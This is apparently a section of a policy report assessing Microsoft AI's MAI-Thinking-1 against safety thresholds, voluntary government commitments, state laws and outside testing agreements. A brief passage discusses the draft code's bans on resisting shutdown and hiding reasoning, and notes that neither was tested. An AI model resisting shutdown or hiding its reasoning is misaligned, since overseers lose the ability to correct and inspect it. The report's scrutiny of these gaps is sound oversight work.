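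Reinforcement learning could have used up that margin. The largest job ran on 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated practice answers and 768 updated the model. If every chip had done arithmetic as fast as in pre-training, the job would have crossed the threshold in 11 to 14 days. Chips usually do arithmetic much more slowly when they generate text, so several weeks is more realistic. Microsoft AI doesn't give the job's length. The team also reused reasoning examples from the training of earlier models, and the total depends on whether the computation behind those examples counts.

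So the model's total may have been above or below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it was far below the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. If it was below Europe's threshold, the framework didn't require either stage of testing. If it was above, Microsoft had to run the leading indicator assessment, but had to test for dangerous capabilities only if the model showed "frontier capabilities".

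It probably didn't show them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of professional software engineering, it scored 52.8% against 58.6% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, it scored 46.0% against 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Microsoft could therefore have skipped the dangerous-capability tests without breaking the framework, whether the model was above or below the threshold. Skipping them would be defensible for a model that trailed others already on sale. But publishing the total computation would do Microsoft little harm and would show whether the first stage was mandatory.

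### The model cards and the August version

Microsoft AI's June *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains very little information about safety. Under safety techniques, it mentions "Humanist Superintelligence principles" and refers readers to the technical paper. It leaves six fields blank, including training time, supported languages and the acceptable use policy. It also gives July 2025 as the training data cut-off, whereas the technical paper lists web pages up to September 2025 and books up to March 2026.

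*MAI-Thinking-1*, the later card in Microsoft's model catalogue, is more useful because it sets limits. Microsoft warns customers against using the model as the sole basis for medical, legal, financial or hiring decisions, and says it hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. Customers who connect the model to tools are responsible for the security of that connection. These warnings match the gaps in the red teaming, and Microsoft deserves credit for including them. Like the June card, this one gives no risk level under the framework.

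The June results may no longer describe the model on sale. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), dated 12 August, reports training data from as late as July 2026, a month after the paper came out. The catalogue card still lists the model's version as 1 June. If Microsoft trained the model further over the summer, customers in the public preview are using a somewhat different model from the one in the paper. Most such changes are harmless, but the team's own release rule is based on the assumption that each new candidate needs testing again.

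### Other MAI models

The main public account of the checks on the team's image generators is a case study in the 2026 transparency report. In it, Microsoft describes how it released MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 with several layers of protection, starting with training and testing. The case study is better evidence about the company's ordinary release process than about the frontier framework.

By mid-September 2026, Microsoft AI's catalogue also included MAI-Image-2.6, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, MAI-Transcribe-2 and MAI-Voice-2. The most interesting release for safety is MAI Cyber 1 Flash, which Microsoft AI announced as part of a product called MDASH. The framework tracks cyberattacks, so a rating for this model would be especially informative. However, "Flash" usually denotes a small, fast model, which could easily stay under every computing threshold that triggers the framework.

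### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

The tests of MAI-Thinking-1 measured compliance with policies that Microsoft AI doesn't set out in the paper. The division did publish a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) on 14 September 2026, and invited comments in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The consultation was to last six weeks, with a revised version due around the end of the year. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft AI wasn't yet using the code in training, so it can't explain how any current MAI model behaves.

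The draft combines a chain of command, which settles whose instructions a model follows when they conflict, with hard limits that no instruction can override. Its rules include bans on resisting shutdown and on hiding reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Bishop discussed the draft alongside calls from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow AI development. Such a code is a much smaller step than a slowdown, since it governs how models behave without limiting the pace of development.

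Businesses that build on MAI models have reason to read the chain of command closely. Hennis (2026) addressed them directly in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, stressing that the code covers Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that it hosts. A customer could lose the code's protections by switching models inside the same Microsoft service. The chain of command is not entirely new to the team, which had already trained MAI-Thinking-1 on conflicting instructions from platform owners, developers and users so that the model would learn whose to put first.

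The hard limits will be more difficult to train and check. To test whether a model resists shutdown, evaluators need to give it tools, a goal and some opportunity to interfere. But Microsoft AI's red team left tool use out of its work on MAI-Thinking-1. Hidden reasoning is even harder to check for, because a model's written reasoning can look complete while omitting what drove the answer. Some of the team's training may work against the rule on hidden reasoning. The team penalized long reasoning on easy problems and, according to the catalogue card, Microsoft compressed the reasoning examples it trained on. Shorter reasoning takes less compute and is often clearer, but it can leave a human reviewer with less to inspect.

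Enforcement would probably start with the methods used for the older policies, with AI judges scoring answers against the code and release tests rejecting candidate models that break it too often. Microsoft AI wrote the draft code, builds the judges and sets the pass marks, so it will be assessing its own work unless the Office of Responsible AI, the AI Red Team or somebody outside Microsoft also checks finished models against the code. Outsiders could at least compare a model's behaviour with a published code, which they can't do with an unpublished policy.

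In late November 2026 Suleyman said that AI which can't be aligned shouldn't be built. This is simpler and stricter than the closest written commitment, the framework's promise of a pause when mitigation fails. Applying it would require some way of deciding that a model can't be aligned, and the framework has no thresholds for loss of control. Taken literally, and together with his admission in 2025 that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer on safety, his statement would be an argument for stopping well short of superintelligence. In practice somebody would have to judge each model separately, and the published tests of MAI-Thinking-1 didn't examine whether it would deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

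## Promises to governments, legal duties and outside assessments

Microsoft made four sets of public statements to governments about advanced AI between July 2023 and April 2025. All four predate the Superintelligence Team, but they apply to it because Microsoft made them for the whole company. They are voluntary, and the strictest promises cover only very capable models. Whether they constrain the team depends on which of its models they cover and on what people outside Microsoft can check.

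### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Microsoft and Inflection AI, which Suleyman still ran, were among seven companies that accepted eight commitments from the Biden administration. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) endorsed all eight and added others, such as applying the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks.

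The commitments on testing, security and reporting matter most for the team. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies commit to using independent experts to test major new models. They agree to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also agree to restrict access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats. For each significant new model, they commit to publishing its limitations, the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial testing.

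Reporting is the easiest of these to check, and Microsoft AI's technical paper on MAI-Thinking-1 covers much of what the commitment requires. Security is much harder to check, because publishing every detail of how a company protects its model weights would help people steal them. The published evidence on testing falls short, because Microsoft AI reported no structured tests of dangerous capabilities and its own red team did not test tool use.

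That would be a breach only if the commitment covers the model. The model-specific promises apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, MAI-Thinking-1 almost certainly qualifies, because it competes with models several generations newer than GPT-4. If it means the day of release, MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't qualify, and neither would any other model from a company that is still catching up.

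The fixed date seems the better reading, because a moving frontier would exempt every company except the leader, which would be odd for a safety promise. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, also treated GPT-4 as the dividing line, and added that narrower systems seemed to be exempt however capable they were. That could exempt a specialized cybersecurity model such as MAI Cyber 1 Flash.

The White House changed the wording two months later, when eight more companies joined. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the new version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. If that version applied to Microsoft, it would cover each new flagship model from the team.

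The commitments may also be expiring. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Nobody withdrew them when the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. But Europe and California now have laws on testing and reporting, so Microsoft could reasonably argue that parts of its promise have lapsed. The strictest rules in those laws apply only above certain amounts of training computation. A model of MAI-Thinking-1's size could be too small for those rules and no longer covered by the old promise.

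### The statement for the UK summit

In October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked companies about nine areas of safety practice. In its answer, Microsoft (2023) mostly described what it already did and referred readers to OpenAI's answer for how OpenAI's frontier models were built.

In a passage about models it might train itself, Microsoft said it was building the capacity to have independent experts red-team new and highly capable models before release, including tests of dangerous capabilities in biosecurity and cybersecurity. This passage fits the Superintelligence Team better than anything else in the statement. But Microsoft promised only to be ready to run the tests, which is weaker than promising to run them, and it didn't define "highly capable". Because it tied the plan to its July commitment, though, it could hardly claim that being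 ready was enough.

Some of Microsoft's other promises are easier to verify. It repeated a promise to publish a yearly report on responsible AI, and the 2026 edition is the third. It also said its AI Red Team would test all generative AI products it classed as high risk, and the team did test MAI-Thinking-1.

Microsoft supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models, with regular checks on how companies manage risk. Licensing would give an outside body a say before the MAI Superintelligence Team trained or released such a model, which Microsoft's own framework doesn't do.

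### The Seoul commitments

Microsoft made its most demanding promise in May 2024, when it and 15 other organizations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

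Microsoft kept the central promise, at least on paper, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, the month of the French summit. The framework sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and describes what a dangerous model could do in each area. In it, Microsoft also promised to pause if mitigation fails.

The 2026 revision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because it adds loss of control and harmful manipulation without setting thresholds for them. By tracking them, Microsoft accepted that they could pose severe risks, so the commitments seem to require a threshold for each. Companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is impossible if none has been set. Microsoft's best defence is that the commitments allow companies' methods to evolve with the science. However, companies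 also agreed to explain such changes publicly, and Microsoft's change log gives no specific reason for deleting the definition of "frontier capabilities".

The Seoul commitments probably do not cover the team's current models. They apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and MAI-Thinking-1 trailed its strongest rivals on coding and computer tasks. The commitments should matter more if the team succeeds, since a model that equalled the best would be covered.

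### The Hiroshima report

Under the G7 countries' Hiroshima process, companies answer a standard questionnaire and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, publishes the answers. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* dates from April 2025, about seven months before Suleyman announced the team.

Microsoft wrote that qualified outside experts who meet "relevant security standards" help evaluate dangerous capabilities as appropriate, and that experts also advised on which capabilities to track. It said that its AI Red Team manually red-teams models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk, while the teams that develop the others generally test their own. A Superintelligence Team model without that designation could therefore reach its launch review with manual red-teaming only from its developers.

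In the report, Microsoft acknowledged that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings and that scientifically valid ways to evaluate generative AI are only beginning to emerge. The answers are Microsoft's own, and the report doesn't include the test records a reader would need to check them. Microsoft has since joined the OECD-led group drafting a second version of the questionnaire, which will add questions about AI agents. New answers would be useful because the 2025 ones date from when Microsoft still got its best models from OpenAI.

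### Where the law has taken over

Legal duties don't depend on Microsoft's goodwill, but most of them start at a higher level of computation than MAI-Thinking-1 reached. The main ones are these:

| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models and summarize their training data; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
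| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

The EU AI Act's basic duties already apply to the team. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by using the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Microsoft published a model card and a data summary for MAI-Image-1 under the transparency chapter, and describes itself as one of the first companies to do so. The law clearly led to these public documents, but they cover how Microsoft built the model and what it is for, not whether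 it could help someone make a weapon.

The safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and MAI-Thinking-1 may or may not be large enough to count as one. If it is, the Act requires Microsoft to evaluate and reduce the model's systemic risks, whether or not the company follows the code. Microsoft would also have to notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of such models. Outsiders could then learn from the list that MAI-Thinking-1 is in this category, which they can't learn from Microsoft AI's technical paper.

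California's SB 53 could make Microsoft's own framework legally binding. The law requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Breaking a promise to test or pause would then be a legal matter. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. MAI-Thinking-1 is far below that threshold, so the duty depends on whether Microsoft has begun training a much larger model. The law also lets Microsoft write the thresholds in its framework, and compliance with a vague framework is easy to claim.

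New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could examine internal records that Microsoft would never publish, including those showing how executives reached a release decision. This could be the most useful of the state rules because nearly all of the team's reviewers work for Microsoft, but the audits are more than a year away.

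### Testing by governments and private firms

Some outside experts can examine Microsoft's models sooner. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI each signed an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), officials had become alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Microsoft was fairly late to sign such an agreement. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024.

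CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers may also give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing a version without safeguards could fill the main gap in the published tests of MAI-Thinking-1, because it would show how much the model could help someone if it didn't refuse.

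Microsoft also signed an agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research with the institute on testing high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and more reproducible methods for adversarial testing with CAISI. It argued that government institutes have national security expertise that a company can't supply alone. That is a good reason to involve them, and also a reason to doubt that internal testing for these risks is enough.

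CAISI had time to examine MAI-Thinking-1, since the agreement came four weeks before the model's private preview and more than three months before its public one. But Microsoft's announcement refers only to its "frontier models", names no MAI model and contains no test results. Microsoft said it would share what it learned as the partnerships progressed. It described no power for either institute to delay a release, so Microsoft's executives would still decide how to respond to an unfavourable result.

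Over the past year, Microsoft used ten firms with general red-teaming expertise, in addition to the eight specialist firms and government institutes that work on severe risks. It is also building an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, which could help with problems such as MAI-Thinking-1's weaker refusals in Yoruba and Burmese. More testers should find more faults, but readers can't tell from the number of firms which models they tested or how much access they had.

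### Suleyman's call for disclosure

Suleyman has argued for more outside scrutiny than any of these arrangements guarantee. On 14 September 2026, the day Microsoft AI published its draft code of conduct, he told Fortune that labs should coordinate on safety and that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access at the company.

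Suleyman was more cautious about evaluators of that kind. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that Suleyman saw several obstacles, including finding a neutral third party, defining what the evaluators would do, setting a start date and settling the details with regulators. Suleyman also declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other labs were discussing.

These difficulties matter for evaluators who would work inside a company, but much less for disclosure. Microsoft already has agreements with two government institutes that could serve as the neutral party. Without waiting for a pact, Microsoft could send them the full capability results for every MAI model and publish at least the training computation and the framework's risk rating. If other labs held back, Microsoft would lose little, since its published results already show where MAI-Thinking-1 trails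 its rivals. Suleyman runs the division that holds most of this information, so he is unusually well placed to act on his own proposal.

### How outsiders have graded Microsoft

In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording directly from the text. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required.

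Microsoft scored 73.3% (22 of 30 points), compared with an average of about 53%. It ranked fourth, behind OpenAI at 83.3%, Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Its 66.7% for model weight security tied for the best score in that category, where eleven companies scored zero. It received one of three points for red-teaming because the researchers found too little evidence of organized testing by outsiders or of tests on every risk that the commitment lists.

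This is a respectable result, but it covers Microsoft's conduct before the Superintelligence Team existed. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for Microsoft can't have been one of the team's. The score also measures disclosure as much as conduct. A company gets no credit for guarding its weights well if it doesn't disclose this, but it can get a full point for taking one modest step and publishing it. The researchers acknowledged both problems and put much of the blame on the commitments, which are vague and, apart from the one on public reporting, give the public no way to verify compliance.

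Microsoft could probably now get some of its missing points easily. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Microsoft would presumably get the same point for its May 2026 agreement, which would raise its score to 76.7%. It might get another for having outside vendors test MAI-Thinking-1. Neither point would require Microsoft to publish results on dangerous capabilities, so its score could rise without outsiders learning much more about the risk.

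Microsoft has also given its own account of how it kept the promises. A year after the White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress across the group on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues' own findings largely agreed with hers.

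One of the points Microsoft missed is directly relevant to who can stop the team. The White House text commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, Suleyman's former company, met this standard.
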